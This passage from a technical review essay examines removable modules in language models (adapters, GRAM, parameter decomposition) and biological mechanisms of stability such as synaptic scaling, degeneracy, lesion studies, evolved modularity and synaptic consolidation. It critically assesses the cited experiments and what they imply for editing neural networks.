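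This comparison seems to favour REX, because the developer puts the hazardous experts back for the further training, so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and deletes them again before release. Somebody who fine-tunes the released model would not have those experts. The result is good evidence that a developer can continue training without undoing the removal, but weaker evidence that the removal would survive an outsider's fine-tuning.

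### Removable adapters

Adapters, which leave the original weights frozen, are the simplest kind of removable module. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compared adapters with direct changes to the shared weights in two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The measure was

recoverability = 1 − (KL after rollback / KL before rollback)

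where KL is the divergence from the original model's output probabilities. A full return to the old behaviour gives 1, and no return gives 0. Adapters scored 1, and changes to shared weights scored 0.

Both scores follow from how the test was set up. Removing an adapter restores the original calculation exactly, whatever the adapter had learned, and Konduru describes this recovery as exact "by construction". The models with altered weights had no saved copy to return to, so their divergence stayed at its peak. With a saved copy, they would also have scored 1. The practical advantage of adapters is that they take up less storage, since a developer can keep one base model and a small file for each change.

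The measurements add little to this argument, and some are faulty. For partial removals, Konduru reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL divergence) of up to 9.63, but this measure cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

Exact rollback also works only for a change that stays separate. If a developer trains a second adapter while the first is attached, the second learns to work with the first one's output, so removing the first may disrupt the second. Adapters trained separately can also interfere with each other. When Roland and colleagues attached LoRA adapters for four subjects at once, the network did worse on virology than with the virology adapter alone. GRAM's modules did not have this problem, although Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference.

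### Looking for modules in a finished network

Finding modules that ordinary training has already produced would be more convenient. Early attempts to remove a concept by deleting the parts associated with it were not very successful. Cloud and colleagues cite Lo and colleagues (2024), who found that models could relearn a removed concept very quickly.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take a different approach. At the company Goodfire, they developed a method that splits every weight matrix into simple pieces:

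W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads the input along one direction and writes its output along another, as in singular value decomposition. But there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and training selects them so that the network needs only a few on any one input.

A second network estimates the importance g of each piece for each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every piece by some number m between g and 1, and trains the pieces to keep the model's output nearly unchanged:

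KL(original output, output with scaled pieces) ≈ 0 for every allowed choice of m

A piece with g = 1 must stay intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be weakened or removed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and searches for those that do the most damage.

This adversarial search is useful because errors can cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would wrongly confirm that these two are unimportant. The search can expose the mistake by removing just one of them.

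Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They then used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, which they present as a proof of concept. One edit in a small model cannot establish that this approach causes fewer side effects than ROME or AlphaEdit. Establishing that would require making the same edits with each method and testing abilities far from the subject of the edits.

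The ablation test covers only pieces that become weaker or disappear, since m never exceeds 1. An edit that strengthens a piece, or changes what it writes, could still affect an input on which removing the piece was harmless.

### When does separation help?

Separate modules are useful only if the tasks would otherwise interfere, which depends partly on how many dimensions the network uses to represent them. Suppose training for one task shifts a network's internal vector by one unit along some direction, and another task uses the vector's component along a different direction. That component changes by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For random directions in n dimensions, the typical size of this cosine is 1/√n, which is about 0.71 for n = 2 and 0.14 for n = 50. With many dimensions, two tasks can therefore interfere little even without separate modules.

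Korte and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with small recurrent networks. The networks learned where each of six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. They then learned a second set of plants, for which the angle was the same, slightly different or very different, before returning to the first set. One design had a single group of 50 units, while the other had two separate groups of 25, one for each set of plants, with a shared output layer.

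To vary how many dimensions the networks used, Korte and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. With large initial weights, the networks used many dimensions, and the two designs performed about equally well. With small initial weights, they used few. In that case, learning a very different angle overwrote much of what the single group had learned about the first plants, while the modular network kept its earlier knowledge.

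Korte and colleagues acknowledge that the number of dimensions may not be the only cause, because the scale of the initial weights also affects training. The modular network also benefited from a design that sent each set of plants to its own group. Text rarely comes with such a clear label, and we cannot tell from these small networks how much a language model would gain.

### What separation costs

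Modules that share nothing cannot learn from one another. In the experiment with plants, the modular network showed little transfer from the first task to the second, even when the angle was the same and the earlier learning should have helped.

The same problem affected DEMix, an earlier design for language models that gives each domain its own module in place of a shared MLP layer. Roland and colleagues found that it did poorly when some domains had little data, because every module had to learn the basics of language separately. GRAM avoids this with its large shared core, but knowledge from a domain can also spread into the core. If text about virology updates the core more often, the model becomes better at virology, but more of that ability remains after the developer removes the virology module.

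Before training the modules, a developer also has to decide which abilities to isolate, and some abilities overlap too much to separate. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. If the shared knowledge stays in the core, removing the weapons module leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in place. If that knowledge goes into the module, removing the module also makes the model worse at vaccine work.

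## Which biological mechanisms have been proposed as models, and how well do they fit?

Animals keep most of their abilities while their brains learn, lose cells and replace connections, so researchers often look to biology for ways to keep an artificial network stable. They have drawn on neurons that adjust their own sensitivity, circuits in which different parts can do the same job, modular wiring, and the protection of connections that store important memories. Each of these has an artificial counterpart, but most of the counterparts resemble the biology only loosely.

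A neuron in the brain sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength corresponds roughly to a weight in an artificial network. But synapses keep changing throughout an animal's life, while a trained language model's weights stay fixed until someone edits the model or trains it further.

### Homeostatic synaptic scaling

Much of the brain's learning seems to follow Hebbian rules, which strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. Chistiakova, Bannon and colleagues explain why such rules are unstable on their own (*Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*, 2015). A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. In a simulated neuron with 100 inputs, every synapse reached its maximum strength within 100 seconds, and the neuron's firing rate rose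 from 1.8 to 6.3 spikes per second although its inputs were no more active. With a rule that favoured weakening, the neuron almost stopped firing, even when its inputs became three times as active.

Synaptic scaling counteracts drift in a neuron's activity. Excitatory synapses make a neuron more likely to fire. The neuron weakens them when its activity stays far above its usual level for hours or days, and strengthens them when its activity stays far below that level for as long. In the standard account, it multiplies the strengths of all these synapses by the same factor, which preserves their ratios.

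Suppose a neuron's output is 0.6 × input 1 + 0.2 × input 2, and both inputs are usually 10. The output is then 8, of which 6 comes from input 1 and 2 from input 2. If both inputs fall to 5, the output falls to 4. The neuron can get back to 8 by doubling both weights or by adding 0.4 to each, with different results:

| Weights | Total output, inputs at 5 | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
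| 0.6 and 0.2 (no adjustment) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.2 and 0.4 (doubled) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.0 and 0.6 (0.4 added) | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Only doubling restores the original contributions of 6 and 2. In *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems*, Suen and Navlakha (2022) point out that rules that use multiplication for both increases and decreases preserve ratios in general. They find such rules in ant foraging as well as in synapses.

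However, restoring a neuron's activity does not always restore its function. If input 1 disappears and input 2 stays at 10, the output falls from 8 to 2. Multiplying the weights by 4 brings it back to 8, but the neuron now reacts four times as strongly to input 2, and its output carries no information about input 1.

### The activity-blockade experiments

Turrigiano, Leslie and colleagues (1998) introduced the idea of synaptic scaling in *Activity-dependent scaling of quantal amplitude in neocortical neurons*, using experiments on cultured neurons. Prolonged silencing strengthened the synapses, and prolonged overactivity weakened them. Experimenters usually measure these changes through miniature currents, which are a neuron's small responses to single packets of transmitter.

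Later studies confirmed the strengthening but raised doubts about its trigger. In *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* (2015), 24 hours with TTX, a toxin that stops all spikes, raised the average miniature current to 147 per cent of normal. CNQX, a drug that blocks the receptors at most excitatory synapses, raised it to 143 per cent, although the neurons kept spiking at a moderately reduced rate. The neurons therefore seemed to respond to missing input rather than to their own low firing rate. For synapses that inhibit a neuron, *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that scaling responds to changes in spiking rather than to missing input.

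Synaptic scaling also may not multiply all currents by a single factor. *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors* (2014) found that 48 hours of TTX raised the average current from 19.7 to 28.0 picoamperes, and described the increase as multiplicative. The 2024 paper on inhibitory synapses applied a stricter test to excitatory ones, ranking the currents from treated and untreated cultures by size and dividing each treated value by the untreated value of the same rank. A single factor would give the same ratio at every rank, but the ratio rose across at least three quarters of the range in cultures from three laboratories.

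In living animals, *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* (2007) found stronger miniature currents in three of four cases, but none of the three increases could be explained by multiplying all the currents by the same factor. If the neuron in the example multiplied its larger weight by 2.1 and its smaller one by 1.7, the total would return to 8, but the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller would change from 3 to about 3.7. Real scaling may therefore preserve the order of the inputs by strength but not their exact proportions.

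Speed is another problem. Chistiakova and colleagues argue that a process that takes hours or days, and needs a large and lasting change to start it, cannot hold Hebbian learning in check from moment to moment. They favour heterosynaptic plasticity, in which synapses that took no part in the learning also change. The bursts of activity that trigger Hebbian learning also trigger heterosynaptic plasticity, which works just as fast.

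In *Functional strengthening through synaptic scaling upon connectivity disruption in neuronal cultures*, Estévez-Priego, Teller and colleagues (2020) tested whether scaling helps a whole network withstand damage. They disrupted the connections in eight cultures with gradually increasing doses of CNQX and measured global efficiency, which is high when strong connections link most parts of a network by short routes. Efficiency rose by about 20 per cent on average at mild doses, then declined steadily at higher doses until activity stopped. Simulations reproduced the rise only if the surviving connections grew stronger.

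This makes scaling a plausible cause, but the experiment lasted 75 minutes, and scaling normally takes much longer. Higher efficiency also doesn't mean the network worked as before. In one culture, efficiency rose by 8 per cent while coordinated bursts of activity fell from about 7 to 4.4 per minute.

### When local corrections destabilise a network

A neuron can also regulate itself by changing its firing threshold, the amount of input it needs in order to fire. Harnack, Pelko and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of Neuronal Networks with Homeostatic Regulation*, analysed this with three equations:

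τ₁ × rate of change of firing = g(input − threshold) − firing

τ₂ × rate of change of average = firing − average

τ₃ × rate of change of threshold = average − target

The function g converts input into firing. The time constants τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ set how slowly each quantity changes, so a larger τ₃ makes homeostasis slower. If firing stays above the target, the threshold keeps rising until firing comes down.

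For a single neuron, the correction is stable as long as

τ₃ > α × τ₁τ₂ / (τ₁ + τ₂)

where α is the slope of g at the target. With α = 1, τ₁ = 10 milliseconds and τ₂ = 50, the limit is about 8 milliseconds. Above 220 milliseconds, there are not even temporary oscillations. Real neurons take hours or days to adjust their thresholds, so they seem to have an enormous safety margin.

The margin shrinks when neurons excite one another. Let w be the strength with which the network's activity feeds back into itself. Without homeostasis, the network is stable whenever w is below 1. Applying the same stability test to Harnack and colleagues' network equations gives

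τ₃ > τ₁τ₂ / [(1 − w) × (τ₁ + (1 − w)τ₂)]

The limit is 125 milliseconds for w = 0.8 and 800 milliseconds for w = 0.95. This agrees with the simulations, which used a τ₃ of 500 milliseconds. Activity settled smoothly without feedback, oscillated for a while at w = 0.8, and never stopped oscillating at w = 0.95. Strong feedback makes the network slow to respond, so the threshold keeps rising after it is high enough, and then falls too far.

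Slow circuits need even slower homeostasis. In a network that holds a signal for about a second, a homeostatic time constant (τ₃) of 7 seconds was stable but badly distorted the signal, while one of 7 minutes largely preserved it. Adding intermediate steps to the feedback loop made matters worse, even though it slowed the loop as a whole.

Remme and Wadman (2012), in *Homeostatic Scaling of Excitability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that stability also depends on how quickly different types of neuron adjust relative to each other. They simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, each of which adjusted its own excitability, and raised the outside input by 50 per cent. When the excitatory neurons adjusted 2.5 times as fast as the inhibitory ones, activity returned to normal. When both adjusted at the same speed, activity grew until the network suddenly fell silent, then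 slowly built up again.

The instability arises because an overactive inhibitory neuron responds by becoming less excitable, which reduces the inhibition of the excitatory neurons. The network fails even though each neuron's rule is sensible for that neuron alone. The instability disappeared when fewer than 30 per cent of the inhibitory neurons adapted. But even well-timed adjustment could not stabilise a network whose excitatory connections had become too strong relative to its inhibition.

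Both studies model excitability instead of synaptic strength, so their exact limits do not apply to synaptic scaling. However, any artificial network whose components correct themselves has the same general problem, because a rule that is stable in one component may not be stable in a network of them.

### Do artificial networks have anything like homeostasis?

The threshold in Harnack and colleagues' model adds up errors over time, so it keeps moving until firing reaches the target. A frozen transformer has nothing comparable across inputs. After a developer ablates an attention head, the later components start fresh on every text, so the ablation does as much damage on the thousandth text, on average, as on the first. Attention carries information forward within a text, so a model might adjust over a long document, but the adjustment would end with the document.

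A fixed response that offsets 60 per cent of a loss always leaves 40 per cent. Feedback that corrects 60 per cent of the remaining error at each step leaves 40 per cent after one step, 16 per cent after two, and eventually almost nothing. Self-repair behaves like the fixed response, and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured were in place before any ablation, so it looks more like fixed opposition or redundancy than regulation.

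Normalisation layers resemble synaptic scaling more closely, since they divide a whole vector by one number and so keep the ratios between its entries. But they also act on one input at a time and keep no record of the vector's usual size. The scale factor that Chen and colleagues apply after removing a layer does use such a record, but the developer measures the error and makes a single correction.

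Some researchers have built networks that regulate themselves during learning. Bell, Duffy and Fairhall (2024), in *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, took inspiration from HVC, a brain area that times the song of zebra finches. The birds can still sing after a cut through this area. When Wang and colleagues made some HVC neurons more excitable, those neurons came to receive more inhibition and less excitation, as expected from an error-correcting mechanism.

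Bell and colleagues searched for learning rules that would keep a simulated circuit of 33 neurons firing in a fixed sequence while its synapses randomly vanished and reappeared. The best rules combined Hebbian learning with a small constant strengthening of every synapse and a weakening that grew with the receiving neuron's activity. When a neuron loses inputs and goes quiet, its incoming synapses therefore strengthen until it fires again.

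In 100 test networks, each synapse had a 90 per cent chance of surviving the disruption. The new rule kept time better than an older rule with hard limits on synaptic strength, by about 0.45 standard deviations. But a rule learned without synapse loss beat the older one by almost as much (0.44), so this comparison provides little evidence that the extra homeostatic terms caused the improvement.

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven biological mechanisms to a simple network and removed them in turn. Homeostasis did the most to help the network generalise after memorising its training examples. Leon used two small artificial tasks and did not test whether the network stayed stable after a change. Leon suggests that large language models might also benefit, but these experiments don't support that conclusion.

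Hakim (2026) makes the strongest claims, in *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks*. His network combines corrections on four timescales, from 5 milliseconds to hours. One multiplies the weights by 0.996 when recent activity is too high and by 1.004 when it is too low, so halving a weight takes 173 corrections. Another reduces unusually large activations by 5 per cent in what the method defines as an emergency.

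Hakim reports higher accuracy than existing methods and no catastrophic failures in classifying molecules, graphs and images. These tasks are far simpler than generating text, and the emergency rule's fixed thresholds may not suit other networks. In a language model, for example, such a rule might do harm by suppressing the unusual vectors of first tokens.

Homeostasis could also work against a developer who removes a component to get rid of a behaviour. A rule that restores average activity would respond to the removal as it would to damage, and might bring part of the behaviour back.

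### Degeneracy and backup

Edelman and Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function, occurs throughout biology. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter sequences stand for the same amino acid. Strict redundancy, by contrast, means having identical copies. Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling*, compare degeneracy to temperature in physics, since many arrangements of moving particles give the same temperature.

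The best-known demonstration in a nervous system comes from a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

This result applies to whole solutions and doesn't imply that their parts are interchangeable. Suppose two circuits must each produce 6, and one computes 2 × 3 while the other computes 6 × 1. If they swap their second factors, they produce 2 × 1 = 2 and 6 × 3 = 18. The same problem arises with two trained networks of equal accuracy, which is why a part moved between them usually needs a translation layer.

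An experiment with mice comes closer to testing backup. In 2016, Li, Daie and colleagues recorded from the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while mice waited to make a movement they had already chosen. When the experimenters briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the chosen movement. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the information about the choice did not come back, so the intact side had evidently restored the silenced one in the first case. Each side could still maintain its own activity after the fibres connecting the hemispheres were cut, so the brain holds two working copies.

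The two hemispheres exchange signals continuously, so the intact one can correct the other after the disturbance ends. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the nearest counterpart in a transformer, because they can supply the right name when the main heads are missing. But nothing in the model restores the main heads. In a transformer, information about a token passes through the layers only once, and later layers can at most compensate for an earlier layer's missing output.

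Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues propose building degeneracy into artificial networks by using varied types of spiking neurons, controlled by signals modelled on neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond). They argue that when one neuromodulator system in the brain is impaired, another can adapt to preserve essential functions. They report no test of whether their design for artificial networks keeps behaviour stable after a part fails.

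### Inferring function from damage

Backup complicates one of the oldest methods in neuroscience, inferring what a brain region does from what an animal or patient loses when that region is damaged. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested the method on a network small enough to examine thoroughly. The network played the arcade game Space Invaders, with 12 numbers describing the screen as input and six possible actions as output. An evolutionary program produced its wiring. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

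The researchers first removed one neuron or one connection at a time. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including this one, had almost no effect. This may be because neuron 0 sends misleading signals when it lacks its self-connection, and removing the neuron stops those signals.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

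Shapley value = average over random orders of removal of (score before removing the part − score after)

Suppose a network scores 1 as long as at least one of two parts works. Removing either part alone leaves the score at 1, so both look useless. But removing the second part as well lowers the score to 0. Each part is removed second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the full score.

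By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network. The two methods also disagreed about which neurons hindered performance. Removing either neuron 4 or neuron −5 alone improved the score, while Shapley values identified neuron −4 as the hindrance. In a few pairs, removing the second part restored performance that removing the first had damaged. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect when it occurs in animals. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so these interactions were already present in the wiring.

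*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) illustrates the point with an orchestra. If one violinist is missing, the other string players can usually compensate, but losing the whole string section badly harms the performance.

Testing each part separately can mislead even an investigator who has complete access to the system. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor of a simulated microprocessor and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors seemed specific to one game because only that game failed without them. In fact, they performed simple operations that were not specific to any game, and Jonas and Kording called such results "grossly misleading".

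Shapley values take a lot of computation to estimate. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders in which to remove parts. Doing the same for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would require testing about 144,000 damaged versions of the model. A part's Shapley value also depends partly on its effect in networks where most other parts are missing, which nobody would use.

### The evolution of modularity

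Nervous systems contain regions that are densely wired internally and more sparsely connected to each other. Researchers cannot rerun evolution to find out why, so the key experiments are simulations in which a program copies, mutates and selects networks over many generations. *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting When Evolving Neural Networks* (Early, 2019) reviews two explanations from these simulations.

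Kashtan and Alon evolved networks whose goal kept changing while its sub-tasks stayed the same. For instance, a network might have to report whether two conditions both hold, and later whether at least one of them does. A network with a separate module for each condition only has to change how it combines the two answers. Modules evolved, and the changing goals also sped up evolution. But the method fails if successive goals have nothing in common, and the goals have to switch faster than they probably do in nature.

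Clune and colleagues instead penalised networks for each connection, to reflect the resources that wiring uses in a brain. The networks became modular whether or not the goal changed.

Ellefsen and colleagues used connection costs to reduce forgetting. Their modular networks did forget less, but Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, point out that the modules did not correspond to the separate skills. The modularity was structural but not functional, so the experiment couldn't show that keeping skills apart reduced the forgetting.

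Velez and Clune then separated the skills deliberately. Over three years, their simulated animal had to learn which foods were nutritious in summer and which in winter. Each food was a pattern of three bits, and only one bit mattered in each season. Two sources, at opposite ends of the network, released a simulated chemical that switched on learning in nearby neurons. One was active only in summer and the other only in winter.

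With this arrangement, the networks had a separate functional module for each season and no longer forgot one season's foods while learning the other's. In 50 runs per design, they clearly outperformed networks in which learning signals travelled through ordinary connections.

However, the design makes the problem much easier because each season has its own chemical source, feedback input and output neuron. The network never has to infer the season or where to store what it learns. In gradient routing, the developer's labels provide similar information. The foraging network also has only 33 neurons, and its two tasks share little beyond the inputs. A language model's abilities overlap far more, and its training text rarely indicates which ability is being used.

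The evolutionary results are also weak evidence about what training will produce, because developers usually train one network by gradient descent rather than selecting among thousands of variants. They could add a penalty on connections to the training loss, but sparser wiring alone may not make the modules specialise.

### Synaptic consolidation

Learning enlarges some dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses sit. In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues labelled the spines in the motor cortex of mice that had grown as the animals learned to stay on a rotating rod, and then used light to shrink them. The mice lost much of the skill, but not when the spines shrunk were ones that had grown during a different task. The skill therefore depended on particular synapses, which the brain must preserve for the skill to last.

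The brain may have several ways of keeping its overall behaviour stable when one part changes. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues mention dendritic spikes, electrical events within a neuron's branches, which help preserve essential synapses while others change.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues said that synaptic consolidation inspired elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for an earlier task. According to Early, the method let one network learn several Atari games, but it played them less well than networks trained on one game each. Early adapted the penalty to evolved networks and found that it reduced forgetting there too.

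Both processes protect some connections more than others, but they select those connections differently. In the artificial method, the developer decides which task to protect and calculates each weight's importance to it, whereas selection in the brain must rely only on the signals that reach each synapse. The mouse experiment shows that certain synapses are necessary for a skill, but not how the brain identifies them or whether it estimates anything like the artificial method's importance values.

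A newer approach keeps a slowly changing copy of the weights. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, combine it with the current weights separately for each neuron:

weights in use = a × current weights + b × slow weights

slow weights ← β × slow weights + (1 − β) × current weights

With β = 0.999, for example, if a weight jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, its slow copy reaches about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. A controller loosely modelled on neuromodulation uses the current input and a summary of the network's state to set a and b for each neuron.

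Razavi Rohani and colleagues tested NeuMoSync against stronger baselines than are used for most biologically inspired designs. They compared it with about ten methods, including elastic weight consolidation, and tuned the settings of each. The networks ranged from one with two small layers to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. NeuMoSync did especially well at memorising new sets of random labels.

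But the tests mainly measured how well a network keeps learning, and how quickly it adapts to new tasks or relearns old ones. A network that forgets a task can still score well on relearning speed, so the results are not evidence that old behaviour stays unchanged. The shared controller may even make changes less local. It receives information about every neuron and adjusts them all, so an edit to one can alter the weights in use throughout the network.
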